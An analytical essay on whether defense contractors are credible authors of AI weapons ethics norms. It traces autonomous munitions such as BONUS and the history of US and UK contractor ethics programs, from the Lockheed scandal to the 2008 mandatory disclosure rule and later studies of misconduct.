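# Defense contractors as authors of AI ethics norms: the record of industry ethics programs and the credibility problem

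## Why it matters who writes the rules

A defense contractor is a company that sells weapons, software or services to armed forces. American contractors have run formal ethics programs since the 1980s, following a series of bribery and procurement scandals. More recently, contractors in the US and Europe have published principles on artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, and some have helped governments write official ones. Much of this is self-regulation, in which an industry writes and polices its own rules. Critics suspect that much of it is ethics washing, the use of ethical language or ethics bodies to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct.

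In 2018 BAE Systems, a British company and one of the primes, the long-established large arms makers that hold the main contracts, said that there should always be a human in the loop for lethal force. A human in the loop is a person who must approve each use of force. That October, BAE Systems (2018) announced that the US Army was buying BONUS, an artillery shell that releases two smaller munitions over the battlefield. Each can "independently seek out and destroy separate targets" within 32,000 square meters, an area of four to five soccer fields. According to the U.S. Army's *The king of battle gets stronger*, each munition searches for armored vehicles by itself after leaving the shell and fires a penetrator through the roof when it detects one, so nobody approves the particular vehicle.

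Other arms makers sell weapons that work in similar ways. Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organization that campaigns for a ban on such weapons, described one in his survey of the field, *Slippery Slope* (2019). It is a missile that the US prime contractor Raytheon makes with the Norwegian company Kongsberg. Its operators give it a search area and a type of target, and the missile finds the match.

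### What the person in the loop approves

Whether BAE contradicted itself depends on what the person has to approve. A gun crew decides whether and where to fire BONUS. The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) gives the usual defense of homing munitions, that a human has decided to destroy the target and the munition "merely carries out the action". That is convincing for a missile locked on to one particular tank, but less so for BONUS. Its range is up to 35 kilometers, according to BAE Systems' *Bofors 155mm BONUS munition*, and the crew may never see the vehicle that the sensor picks.

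Here, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. BONUS seems to fit, and so does a lot of older equipment. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists air defense systems, robotic sentry guns and "active protection" systems that can all engage targets autonomously. Active protection systems shoot down rockets approaching a vehicle, and they fire without waiting for a person because no person could react in time. So the phrase "always a human in the loop", taken literally, would forbid weapons that armies already use to protect their own soldiers. Arms makers who use the phrase presumably mean something narrower, and they usually get to decide how narrow it is.

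Other definitions leave even more to interpretation. Slijper defines lethal autonomous weapons as those that select and attack individual targets "without meaningful human control", and the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) uses nearly the same test. Under that wording, a company that considers its own controls meaningful can sincerely say that it makes no autonomous weapons. Noel Sharkey, speaking to a UN meeting for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018), pointed out that an autonomous weapon under meaningful human control would, on this definition, no longer be an autonomous weapon. Sharkey also thought "in-the-loop" and its variants too crude to describe how people control weapons. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a UK parliamentary committee, wrote that no universally agreed definition exists, that the task of defining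 these weapons has become politicized, and that this is unlikely to change.

Slijper found that arms makers used "autonomous" as a selling point for years, and that once the public debate began, many rewrote their product descriptions to mention human control or a human in the loop. Lockheed Martin called its long-range anti-ship missile, LRASM, "autonomous" until 2014. The new wording does not show whether the software changed.

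### Ethics programs, and two kinds of ethics

An ethics program is a company's written code of conduct and the training, hotline, audits and discipline meant to enforce it. The code prohibits conduct such as charging hours to the wrong contract or paying for an official's holiday. Training keeps employees from claiming they didn't know the rules. The hotline lets an employee report a manager without going through that manager, and audits are meant to catch violations that nobody reports. Discipline matters because employees quickly notice whether anyone loses a job for breaking the code.

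Much of a US contractor's ethics program is now compulsory. Steven Schooner and Evan Matsuda, in the closing chapter of Schoeni and Vestner's *Ethical Dilemmas in the Global Defense Industry* (2023), write that statute and regulation demand "complex, sophisticated, and costly compliance regimes". They also concede that compliance is more about rules than about ethics. That is a fair description of what the hotlines and audits mostly deal with, and the difference between following rules and acting ethically is easy to lose.

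Procurement ethics covers how a contractor deals with its customer, including fraud, bribery and honest pricing. Product ethics covers what a contractor builds, to whom it sells and how the product may be used. The industry's long record of ethics programs is nearly all in procurement ethics, while its AI principles are nearly all about product ethics. The two overlap, since a bribe can put a bad weapon in the wrong hands, and Mark Pyman, another contributor to the 2023 volume, argues that civilians and soldiers die because of corruption in defense. But the two kinds of ethics pose different enforcement problems.

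If a contractor overcharges for a radar, the injured party is the government, which has lawyers, control of the next payment, and auditors who can compare the invoice with the time sheets. If the same contractor sells a missile that picks out targets too freely, the injured party may be a sailor on a civilian ship, who has no contract with the buyer or the seller and no right to see the test data. The customer may have asked for exactly that missile, so neither side of the sale may have a reason to complain.

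There is a serious argument that contractors should stay out of product ethics altogether. General Dynamics, another US prime contractor, holds that governments should choose the weapons, the buyers and the uses, and calls these choices "inherently governmental responsibilities", according to *Dirty Profits 7* (2019), a study by the campaign group Facing Finance of arms companies and the banks that fund them. Facing Finance reads this as an attempt to escape responsibility for exports. It may be, but voters can remove a government that starts a bad war and not a board of directors. Philip Nichols takes the opposite position in Schoeni and Vestner's volume. He argues that defense firms owe their primary duties to society at large and to the people their weapons might harm, and that society lets them profit from a distorted market on that condition.

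A contractor that publishes AI principles has partly abandoned the General Dynamics position, because it has accepted that some choices about the product are its own. A good record on billing then only partly supports its case. It would show that the company can write a code, train people in it and punish those who break it, but not that the company will turn down a sale.

### A market with one main buyer

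The hundred biggest arms producers took in a record $766 billion from arms and military services in 2025, up 7.7% from the year before, according to SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026). The 38 American companies among them accounted for $352 billion, according to Xinhua's *World's top arms makers post record revenues of 766 bln USD* (2026). The two fastest growers, Anduril and Palantir, are both American and new to the list. Anduril's arms revenue rose 115% and Palantir's rose 67%. Both are neo-primes, newer venture-backed companies built to sell military technology, and AI is central to what they sell.

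Most of these companies depend on very few customers. In 2017 the US government accounted for 85% of Northrop Grumman's sales, according to Facing Finance. BAE's sales are more spread out, but by the figures in Privacy International's *Dual-use tech* the US accounts for 43% of them, the UK for 27% and Saudi Arabia for 9%, which leaves about a fifth for everyone else. A contractor that refuses to sell a cruise missile to its home defense ministry has few other buyers for it and will probably lose the order to a competitor.

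Governments also depend on their contractors. When only a handful of companies can build a fighter jet, a defense ministry can't easily stop dealing with one of them. Schooner and Matsuda say a generation of US data shows that the government almost never bars large, important contractors from competing for its work, while it suspends or debars small ones in "staggering numbers". A large prime contractor therefore has little reason to expect the heaviest penalty its customer can impose.

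Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking claims about these weapons. The Pentagon maintains that LRASM is only semiautonomous and that humans are sufficiently involved in its targeting decisions. It may be right, but Slijper recounts that when The New York Times asked how the missile chooses a target, Lockheed and the Pentagon agency that first developed it declined to comment, saying the information was classified.

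Slijper's own survey had the same problem. PAX wrote to 50 arms makers asking whether they were involved in lethal autonomous weapons and whether they had a policy on them. Only one US company answered. PAX rated 30 of the 50 "high concern", 16 "medium concern" and four "best practice". A company could be rated "high concern" for working on relevant technology and not sending a meaningful reply, so the ratings reflect failure to reply as well as conduct. Slijper also declined to draw conclusions about how autonomous the products were, because too much of the technical information isn't public.

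Jessica Tillipman and Vijaya Surampudi, also writing in the 2023 volume, report that some large contractors treat their ethics programs as proprietary and confidential because they fear competitors would exploit them.

A contractor generally needs a government license to sell a weapon abroad, and Roger Carr, as BAE's chairman, said that the weapons business was more heavily regulated than any other industry, according to The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*. His point is reasonable, but an export license mainly settles who may have the weapon, not how the weapon should choose its targets. The licensing government also has a stake in how that second question is answered. Schooner and Matsuda note that foreign orders spread the cost of production, so the Pentagon pays less per unit for many of its own weapons when its suppliers export more.

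Contractors have knowledge that rule-makers need, but they also have a financial interest in the rules. Their engineers know how often a sensor mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, what the software does when it loses its data link, and which safeguards would be cheap to add. A workable rule on autonomous targeting depends on that knowledge, most of which exists only inside the companies. The same companies lose money if the rule is strict. Kongsberg, for instance, puts the chance of its naval missile attacking a civilian ship by mistake at close to zero. It is better placed than anyone to estimate that risk, but it also has a financial interest in a low estimate.

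Defense contractors that help write AI ethics rules have a conflict of interest even if everyone acts in good faith. US procurement rules deliberately use profit to motivate efficient work, and company directors have duties to shareholders. An engineer can sincerely believe that the safeguards already in the product are the ones a sensible rule would require.

### Four questions to ask of any norm

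Since outsiders can rarely inspect the weapon, they have to judge the norm by features they can see. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Does it rule out something the firm could otherwise sell?
2. Does anyone outside the firm check it?
3. What does a breach cost?
4. Can the firm drop it alone?

Kosher certification of packaged food is a civilian example. A biscuit maker that wants the symbol on its packet must give up ingredients such as lard, so the norm excludes real products. An independent agency inspects the factory. If it finds a breach, it can withdraw the symbol, and the maker loses the customers who shop by it. The norm is weaker in that the maker can end the arrangement whenever it likes, but it then has to take the symbol off the packet, so customers find out. By contrast, the phrase "made with care" on a rival's packet rules out no biscuit, no one inspects for it, and the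 company can delete it at the next print run.

Replies to the PAX survey show how much defense companies' norms differ in what they rule out. ST Engineering of Singapore answered that it complies with Singapore's laws, UN sanctions and the treaties Singapore has signed. It already had those obligations, so its statement ruled out no additional products. Another company reported a policy, drawn up by its ethics committee, that prohibits developing any system capable of firing a weapon without human intervention. Read literally, that policy excludes a class of products that other companies sell.

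A defense contractor will find it harder than a biscuit maker to give good answers about who inspects its compliance, what a breach leads to, and how easily it can drop the norm. Inspectors would need security clearances, and the government that grants them is usually also the customer. A breach has little consequence if the customer wanted the forbidden feature, because a contractor has no shoppers who would walk away. How easily a norm can be dropped depends largely on where it is written down. A company can change a web page in an afternoon and a board policy at its next meeting, but changing a contract takes the customer's consent, and changing a statute takes a legislature. The policy against weapons that fire without human intervention came from the company's own ethics committee, which could presumably rewrite it.

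## From an industry code to a legal duty, 1975 to 2009

American contractors built their ethics programs over about thirty years, usually expanding them after a scandal to address the conduct it had exposed. The next scandal then tended to involve conduct the rules did not yet cover.

### Lockheed and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act

In August 1975 Lockheed Aircraft, a forerunner of Lockheed Martin, admitted paying more than $200 million to foreign consultants over the previous five years. Some $106 million went to Saudi Arabia, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*. Stanley Sporkin, head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of public companies, was watching the Watergate hearings when he realized that companies giving illegal money to politicians must have hidden the payments. His staff went looking for secret funds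 and found that companies had also used them to win business abroad. A reference to a "Lockheed-type" operation in the files of Northrop, a competitor, led them to Lockheed.

A company selling aircraft in an unfamiliar country can legally pay a consultant and has honest reasons to do so, but a large commission also lets it avoid asking where the money goes next. In Japan, the Lockheed scandal reached Kakuei Tanaka, a former prime minister, whom a court later convicted. Lockheed's president, Carl Kotchian, acknowledged the payments and linked them to the company's financial troubles, according to EBSCO. Lockheed was then struggling with cost overruns on its government contracts.

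Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act unanimously in December 1977. The Act made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials, with fines of up to $1 million for the firm and possible jail for its officers. At the SEC's request, it also required public companies to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls. These requirements matter because a company that pays a bribe has to record it as something else, such as a marketing fee.

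Companies also began writing codes of conduct. In 1979 the Ethics Resource Center, a Washington nonprofit, found that 73 percent of the 650 largest US corporations had one, and that half of those had adopted theirs within the previous five years. The share among defense contractors was also 73 percent, but it rose to 92 percent by the end of 1985, while the share among large companies in general hardly changed. So nearly every big contractor already had a code of ethics when the procurement scandals of the 1980s broke.

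### What the codes of 1985 left out

The later figures come from the Center's survey of 61 contractors for the President's Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management, which printed it in *Conduct and Accountability* (June 1986). The Center also read the codes and counted the topics.

| Topic | Contractors whose codes covered it |
| --- | --- |
| Kickbacks | 89% |
| Bribery | 88% |
| Gifts and entertainment for officials | 82% |
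| Accuracy of timecards | 46% |
| Hiring former Pentagon or military staff | 34% |
| Cost allocation | 30% |
| Billing | 27% |
| Defective pricing | 27% |
| Substitution of materials | 27% |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 21% |

The codes covered the scandals of the 1970s thoroughly. But by May 1985 the Pentagon had 131 investigations open against 45 of its 100 largest contractors, and many of these investigations concerned topics near the bottom of the table. One was defective pricing, in which a contractor negotiates a price from cost figures that it knows are incomplete or out of date. Another was mischarging, such as billing hours from a fixed-price job to a contract on which the government reimburses costs. A third was product substitution, which means delivering cheaper or untested parts in place of those the contract specified. The Center acknowledged that companies might cover some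 of these matters in other manuals, but advised the commission not to assume so.

President Reagan had appointed that commission in July 1985. It soon became known as the Packard Commission after its chairman, David Packard, who was also chairman of Hewlett-Packard and a former deputy secretary of defense. A poll it ordered in January 1986 found that the average American believed waste and fraud consumed nearly half the defense budget. Nine in ten respondents thought strict codes of conduct could help, but respondents were almost evenly split on whether contractors would follow codes they had written themselves.

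The commission thought the public was wrong about the scale of the fraud and that inefficiency cost far more than dishonesty. It also doubted that more policing would work. The Pentagon was handling nearly 15 million contract actions a year, and the Justice Department was declining to prosecute about six in ten of the possible fraud cases that agencies sent it. Contractors had come to rely on government auditors to find their mistakes. An accounting firm surveyed more than 210 business units for the commission and found that over a quarter had no formal internal audit function.

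The Ethics Resource Center also suggested that under heavy regulation, employees stop asking whether something is right and ask only whether a rule forbids it. The commission adopted this argument and therefore recommended self-governance, in which each contractor would write a code that fitted its own business, audit itself against that code, and report violations.

The argument about auditors is a good one, but the evidence on internal audits also supports the opposite conclusion. Companies that hadn't checked their own work under government oversight had given little reason to trust them with more of the checking. The commission partly answered this objection by warning contractors that if they did not act, they risked government action that might be "both excessive and unavailing". The recommendation also came from a chairman whose own company, Hewlett-Packard, sold to the Pentagon and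 later joined the pact that followed.

### The Defense Industry Initiative

US defense contractors founded the Defense Industry Initiative (DII), an ethics pact, in June 1986. Eighteen companies drafted it that spring, after the commission's interim report. On June 12 the White House announced that 24 contractors had developed a code, according to the Reagan Library (1986), and by July the pact had 32 signatories. Jack Welch of General Electric was the first chair of its steering committee, according to the Defense Industry Initiative's *About DII*. General Electric had pleaded guilty in 1985 to billing fraud on a Minuteman missile contract.

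The pact had six principles. Each member promised to have and follow a written code, train employees in it, and let them report violations without fear of retribution. It also promised to monitor its own compliance with procurement law and set up procedures for voluntarily disclosing violations to the government. It accepted a responsibility to the other companies in the industry, which in practice meant attending an annual Best Practices Forum. Finally, it accepted a duty to account to the public for how it had kept these promises.

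The forums seem to have been serious, if occasionally quaint. Officials from the Justice Department's procurement fraud unit and the Pentagon's audit agency came to the 1988 meeting in Dallas to say what they thought of the pact. In 1993 members discussed an ethics board game that Martin Marietta had created, and in 1996 they discussed an ethics game on CD-ROM.

Members of the Defense Industry Initiative accounted to the public through a questionnaire. The group's *1996 Annual Report to the Public and the Defense Industry* (1997) reproduces it and explains the procedure. Each member answered 18 questions a year, including "Does the company have a written code of ethics and business conduct?" and one about whether employees could report a suspected violation to someone other than their supervisor. The questions covered whether mechanisms existed, but not how many violations the company had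 found, how many people it had disciplined, or how many disclosures it had made.

From 1987 to 1991, an outside accountant or similar body had to check the answers every year, through either a "review" or an "examination", as the company chose. Question 16, for example, asked whether the company continuously monitored compliance with its code and with procurement law. In a review, the accountant asked managers how the monitoring worked or read the relevant documents. In an examination, the accountant also had to look for evidence that the monitoring took place, for instance by reading internal audit reports. Neither check covered the quality of the program or whether the company had obeyed the law.

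The outside check then became weaker. In 1992 the steering committee decided that members with a clean record needed an outside audit only every three years, and that a company officer could certify the answers in between. From 1995 an officer's certification was enough every year. The committee's reason, that most members had by then passed five annual audits, was fair but limited.

The last question changed more subtly. In the 1986 text, Question 18 asked whether outside accountants had to comment to the board of directors on the effectiveness of the company's procedures. By 1996 the corresponding question asked only whether the board received periodic reports on the program, and the managers who ran the program could write those reports.

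The completed forms went to two accounting firms, Coopers & Lybrand and Deloitte & Touche, which published the results for the group as a whole. Readers could learn that the Defense Industry Initiative judged all its own members to have taken their obligations seriously, but not how any one of the 47 had answered. Of the 38 ethics directors who took part in a survey in the same report, 17 spent a quarter of their time or less on ethics and compliance, and 12 had no staff.

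The principles set no penalty for a member that failed to follow them. If a member had answered "no" on the form, a published total would have fallen by one, and the company would not have been named. Mergers reduced the membership in the mid-1990s, but no company had withdrawn. The pact was weaker than kosher certification on nearly every count. Members gave up no product, eventually certified their own answers, faced no penalty under the pact, and could leave whenever they liked. The serious penalties, such as prosecution or a ban on new contracts, came from the government, which could impose them on members and non-members alike.

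### Critics and defenders

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits for Congress, supported the initiative but was among the first to criticize it, expressing "disappointment in the low number" of companies that had joined. According to GAO's *Defense Management* (1988), the pact then had 45 members, out of some 60,000 Pentagon prime contractors, and the first annual report contained answers from 34 members. The 45 did hold roughly half of the Pentagon's contract awards by value, which weakens the complaint about coverage. GAO also suggested that, if self-governance failed, Congress should seriously consider a law requiring each contractor's management to report every year on its internal controls and an outsider to verify the report.

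Academic critics in the early 1990s had deeper objections. Each member wrote its own code, so the pact set no common standard for the industry. It also did not hold members accountable for weak programs or address the pressures that had produced the frauds, such as a manager's need to win the next contract or hide a cost overrun on the last one.

That objection about pressure seems the hardest to answer. A hotline doesn't change what a program manager loses by reporting bad news.

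The industry's defenders could reply that the pact asked for far more than other companies were doing. When Bentley College surveyed 279 major companies in 1985, only 6 percent had an ombudsman to hear employees' allegations and 35 percent discussed ethics in training. The pact's members committed to ethics training and to some channel for employees' allegations. *The Defense Industry Initiative* (Bonime-Blanc, 2011) calls the pact in many ways the beginning of a revolution in how corporations run internal ethics programs. Insiders also see things that auditors often miss. A clerk who notices a supervisor altering timecards can report it the same afternoon, whereas an auditor might sample those timecards two years later.

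In 1986 Pentagon officials considered requiring contractors to disclose fraud, but they worried about a constitutional problem called "state action". If a company investigates its employees because the government orders it to, a court may treat the company as an arm of the government, and the employees may then have constitutional rights against it. In 1989 Defense Secretary Richard Cheney withdrew a proposed rule on ethics programs, on the ground that codes of conduct are meaningful only when companies adopt them voluntarily.

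### Operation Ill Wind

In September 1986, three months after the companies signed their principles, federal investigators opened Operation Ill Wind, the largest procurement fraud inquiry in US history. Consultants, many of them former officials, were paying people inside the Pentagon for confidential information about contracts and selling it to companies bidding for those contracts.

The most senior official caught was Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the Navy. According to CNN Money (1993), he steered contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars to companies that secretly bought his help, and in the 15 months after he left office in March 1987 he collected more than $500,000 in consulting fees from companies he had befriended. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, bribery and theft in June 1991 (Los Angeles Times, 1991). By the start of 1993 prosecutors had convicted nine government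 officials, 42 consultants and executives, and seven companies. The government had already collected more than $230 million from others when Unisys, one of the seven, settled in September 1991 (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

Unisys and United Technologies, which were also convicted, were on the DII's 1996 membership list. That is embarrassing, but it is weak evidence about whether the pact worked, because the schemes had begun before anyone signed it.

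The Ethics Resource Center's February 1986 report to the Packard Commission is harder to explain away. It warned that contractors especially needed clear standards on bidding and on gathering intelligence about competitors, and that employees might feel no obligation to ask what their consultants were doing. The first DII questionnaire asked only generally whether a member's code covered dealings with consultants. After Ill Wind, the members amended their principles to cover marketing, sensitive information and the control of consultants, the only time they amended them in the first decade.

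### Smaller fines for companies with programs

The next layer came from the courts' side. In November 1991 sentencing guidelines for organizations took effect, and they promised a smaller fine to a convicted company that had an "effective" program to prevent and detect crime. Murphy (1999), in *A Comparative Study of DoD and Non-DoD Ethics Policies and Practices*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, lists the seven factors that judges were to consider:

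1. The company has compliance policies and procedures.
2. High-ranking people oversee them.
3. The company keeps known wrongdoers out of positions of discretion or authority.
4. It trains its employees.
5. It monitors compliance and gives employees a safe way to report violations.
6. It responds consistently to the violations it detects.
7. It evaluates the program and changes it when necessary.

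Most of this would have been familiar to a DII member, but the guidelines added a financial incentive. A judge starts with a base fine, usually tied to the gain or loss from the crime, and multiplies it by a factor that depends on a "culpability score". Every company starts at five points, which gives a multiplier between 1 and 2. An effective program takes off three points, which lowers the multiplier to between 0.4 and 0.8. On a base fine of $10 million, if no other factors apply, the range falls from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. A company could lose the credit if senior managers took part in the crime or if it unreasonably delayed reporting what it had found.

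An ethics program thus became something like insurance for a general counsel. This gave companies outside the defense industry a reason to copy contractors' programs. It also gave all companies a reason to build programs a judge would recognize, which may not be the ones that prevent the most crime. Under the guidelines, failing to stop one offense does not by itself make a program ineffective. That rule is reasonable because no program stops every offense, but it means programs are judged effective mostly by their design.

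Lockheed Martin dates its ethics program to 1995. *Standing Firm Against Corruption* (Taiclet, 2025), a message to employees, marked the 30th anniversary. Lockheed and Martin Marietta, which each had ethics efforts of their own, merged to form the company that year. The new company also inherited a conviction from Lockheed, which had pleaded guilty in January 1995, two months before the merger, to conspiring to violate the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. The case concerned payments to an Egyptian legislator in a sale of C-130 transport planes, and Lockheed agreed to pay $24.8 million. The money was again paid as a consultant's fee, twenty years after the scandal that led to the Act.

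### Boeing and Darleen Druyun

Boeing was also on the DII's list of members in 1996. In 2002 Darleen Druyun, the second most senior acquisition official in the Air Force, was negotiating with Boeing to lease a fleet of aerial refueling tankers. That October, while still handling Boeing's business, she discussed a job with the company's chief financial officer, Michael Sears. She joined Boeing in January 2003 at a salary of $250,000.

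Boeing fired both of them that November, and its chief executive, Phil Condit, resigned a week later. Druyun pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2004. She first insisted that the job talks had not affected her decisions, then admitted that she had agreed to a higher price for the tankers than she thought appropriate, as a parting gift to her future employer. She also admitted favoring Boeing on earlier contracts, partly because the company had given jobs to her daughter and her daughter's fiancé. She received nine months in prison, and Sears received four.

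Separately, Boeing employees had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's confidential documents during a competition to launch military satellites. The Air Force suspended three of Boeing's space units from new contracts in July 2003, and the suspension lasted about 20 months. In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle both matters.

In 1986 the President's Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management urged contractors to write rules on job negotiations with Pentagon employees, after finding that only a third of codes dealt with hiring them. By 2003 Boeing had such rules, and federal law already barred an official from working on a company's contracts while seeking a job there, so a missing rule can't explain the Druyun case. The company's chief financial officer arranged the prohibited hire himself, and an employee who objected would have had to report him.

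### From "should" to "shall"

Until late 2007, under the Pentagon's own regulations, contractors "should" have a written code, ethics training, internal audits, and timely reporting of suspected violations, but all of these were optional. Officials changed the wording in two steps, both through the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government contracts.

The first rule, which took effect on December 24, 2007, required covered contractors to have a written code and a compliance training program, and to display posters with the number of a government fraud hotline. According to GAO's *Defense Contracting Integrity* (2009), prosecutors were by then dealing with a series of fraud cases from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan as well as the scandals at home, and the officials who write the FAR had concluded that optional language was not strong enough to increase compliance.

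The second rule took effect on December 12, 2008. It required federal contractors to report to the government credible evidence of certain offenses and overpayments, a duty contractors call mandatory disclosure. The offenses are federal crimes of fraud, conflict of interest, bribery and illegal gratuities, and violations of the civil False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly bills it falsely. The contractor must write to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, and send a copy to the official in charge of the contract.

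The rule also made contracts specify what an ethics program had to include. Contractors other than small businesses and sellers of commercial items had 90 days from winning a contract to set up an internal control system, with periodic reviews, a hotline that allowed anonymous or confidential reports, and discipline for misconduct and for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The government could suspend or debar a company if one of its principals knowingly failed to disclose an offense or a significant overpayment. This risk lasted until three years after final payment on the contract.

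The Justice Department had asked for mandatory disclosure in May 2007, mainly arguing that voluntary disclosure had failed. The Pentagon had run a voluntary program for two decades, and the officials who wrote the rule accepted that contractors had "largely ignored" it for the past ten years (Federal Register, 2008). One agency's inspector general reported that contractors had failed to report the vast majority of the contractor crimes it investigated. The department also noted that banks and health care providers already had to report fraud.

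Of the 36 respondents who commented on the disclosure clause, 17 opposed it. Their best argument was that voluntary disclosures might have fallen because self-governance was working and companies had less to report, rather than because companies were hiding more. Some respondents thought contractors were now taking problems straight to contracting officers because the official program was slow. Others said the Justice Department should have to show that companies were finding crimes and choosing not to report them.

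Neither side had good data. The number of disclosures could have fallen because companies committed fewer crimes or because they reported fewer of them. The inspector general's caseload is better evidence because it contains crimes that companies committed but did not report. It is still a biased sample, since a problem that a contractor quietly disclosed to its contracting officer and settled there might never reach an investigator. The rule-writers replied that the industry had offered no specific evidence of those quiet disclosures, and that significant numbers of unreported violations were still ending in prosecution.

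The December 2007 rule exempted contracts performed entirely overseas, which provoked an outcry because two wars were under way. In June 2008, while regulators were still writing the final rule, Congress passed the Close the Contractor Fraud Loophole Act. It required timely notice of crimes and overpayments on contracts worth more than $5 million and lasting more than 120 days, including those performed overseas. The final rule goes further than the statute in some ways. For example, it makes contractors that stay silent subject to suspension or debarment.

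Industry did win concessions on the wording. An early draft would have required a report when a contractor had "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone had committed any federal crime in connection with the contract. The final text raised the threshold to "credible evidence" and narrowed the list of crimes. Rule-writers also declined to tell companies what their codes should contain. The Federal Register describes the rule as a framework for managing ethics and making disclosures that prescribes no specific ethical requirements. A contractor could comply without having a policy on what it builds or who buys it.

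The Defense Industry Initiative (DII) continued after the change and now has nearly 80 members, including Microsoft, which supplies the steering committee's vice chair. In the *DII Principles*, which members updated in 2013, each company promises to have a process for both mandatory and voluntary disclosures.

### The survey of 2009

In September 2008, when the second rule was still a draft, GAO surveyed all 57 companies that had won more than $500 million in Pentagon contracts in fiscal year 2006, and all of them replied. Fifty-five reported having ethics programs with written codes and a way for employees to report misconduct, such as a hotline. Fifty-two had internal reviews or audits of their programs, and 51 required ethics training for employees on Pentagon contracts.

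Far fewer contractors, only 34, had a formal policy of voluntarily reporting contract violations to the government. Another ten had no written policy but said they reported violations in practice or encouraged it. Disclosure, the part of the program that would have cost large contractors the most, was still the part they were most likely to leave out 22 years after the first members promised procedures for it.

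The training figures show a similar gap. Only four of the 57 reported training subcontractors' employees, and only 12 reported training independent contractors and consultants, even though consultants had carried the money in the Lockheed case and the stolen information in Ill Wind.

GAO did not test whether any of these programs worked. It relied on the companies' own answers, though it collected documents to support some of them and visited four contractors. Separate studies have tried to measure whether misconduct fell.

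GAO found two weaknesses in how the government would enforce its new rules. First, Pentagon offices that administer contracts had no plans to check whether contractors had set up the programs, because nobody had clearly told them it was their job. Second, contractors with their own hotlines did not have to display the government's hotline poster, even though employees who called a company hotline did not get the same legal protection as those who called the Pentagon's. As a result, workers at a company with a full ethics program could be less protected than workers at a company without one. The Pentagon agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations.

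### BAE, Woolf and the spread abroad

European contractors adopted formal ethics programs later, also after a scandal. The UK's Serious Fraud Office spent two years investigating whether BAE had paid bribes to win its large Saudi contracts. It dropped the case in December 2006, after ministers argued that continuing it would damage national security. In June 2007, after new press allegations about the Saudi payments, BAE asked Lord Woolf, formerly the most senior judge in England and Wales, to chair a committee on the company's ethics.

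The Woolf Committee reported in May 2008, and BAE accepted all 23 of its recommendations. They included a global code of conduct, much tighter control of the advisers who help win foreign sales, and an independent audit of the company's ethical conduct with published results. The committee did not investigate the Saudi allegations, because the terms of reference BAE had set covered only current and future practice. BAE's chairman and chief executive acknowledged to the committee that the company had not always paid enough attention to ethical standards. On paper, the published outside audit was a stronger check than the DII had kept for its members.

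Trade associations then spread the idea across the industry. According to Compliance Week, the Aerospace Industries Association in the US and its European counterpart agreed on joint Global Principles of Business Conduct, and their members launched a forum to promote them. The principles cover corruption, the use of advisers, conflicts of interest and competitors' confidential information. All four are procurement ethics issues, and each had already led to a scandal.

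Outsiders began grading the companies' programs in October 2012, when the anti-corruption group Transparency International published an index of 129 defense companies from 31 countries. Its researchers assessed each company's anti-corruption program with 34 questions on leadership, risk management, policies, training and helplines, then sorted the companies into six bands from A to F. *Raising the bar* (2013), the group's follow-up study, reports that only ten companies reached the top two bands on public information alone. Thirty of the 43 companies from outside North America and Europe were in band F, including ST Engineering, the Singaporean firm that later told PAX it complied with the law.

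The index measured what a company had on paper and was willing to show. Transparency International itself said that good reporting "cannot ensure good company behaviour". When 34 companies let the researchers read internal documents, their average grade rose from D to B. Boeing and Lockheed Martin rose from C to A, while BAE stayed at B.

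## Did ethics programs reduce misconduct?

Research on whether ethics programs made defense contractors more honest is thin. The most direct test is a doctoral thesis, and the main study of whether fines deter contractor fraud is also a student thesis. Both rely on counts of known offenses, which can rise because companies break more rules or because more violations are detected. Better research on other industries gives some support to programs that employees see enforced, but very little to pacts that companies can join and then ignore.

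### Before and after the disclosure rule

The rule that made codes, training and disclosure compulsory for large federal contractors took effect in December 2008, so researchers can compare misconduct before and after that date. Patrignani's business doctoral thesis at Walden University, *Impact of Federal Acquisition Regulation Change on Contractor Misconduct* (2014), compared the top 100 federal contractors in each year from 2006 to 2008 with the top 100 in each year from 2010 to 2012. Its misconduct figures came mainly from a database of settlements, fines and judgments against big contractors, run by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group. Patrignani also scored each company from 0 to 4, with one point each for a formal ethics program, a written code, ethics training and an internal process for reporting violations.

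| Year | Reported instances of misconduct | Companies with a written code | Companies with ethics training | Companies with all four elements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 62 | 57 | 17 | 6 |
| 2007 | 124 | 63 | 20 | 9 |
| 2008 | 115 | 71 | 29 | 18 |
| 2010 | 120 | 92 | 78 | 78 |
| 2011 | 119 | 89 | 78 | 78 |
| 2012 | 32 | 88 | 75 | 75 |

Patrignani tested both changes with a Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which ranks the differences between paired before and after figures by size and compares the rises with the falls. Ethics scores rose in 227 pairs and fell in 26 (z = -12.263, p < .001). Misconduct fell in 96 pairs, rose in 76 and did not change in 128 (z = -0.949, p = .34). If the rule had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three.

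Patrignani concluded that companies had changed their processes and not their behavior. The yearly counts are mixed. Reported misconduct fell from 301 instances in the first three years to 271 in the last three, and the whole drop comes from 2012. Without the unusual years, 2006 and 2012, the totals are 239 before and 239 after. The top 100 contractors also won more money in the later period, so reported instances per contract dollar fell by about a fifth with all six years included, or by about 5 percent without 2006 and 2012. Whether the rule looks useful therefore depends on the 2012 figure, which may be low only because POGO had not yet recorded all of that year's cases when Patrignani collected the data in 2014.

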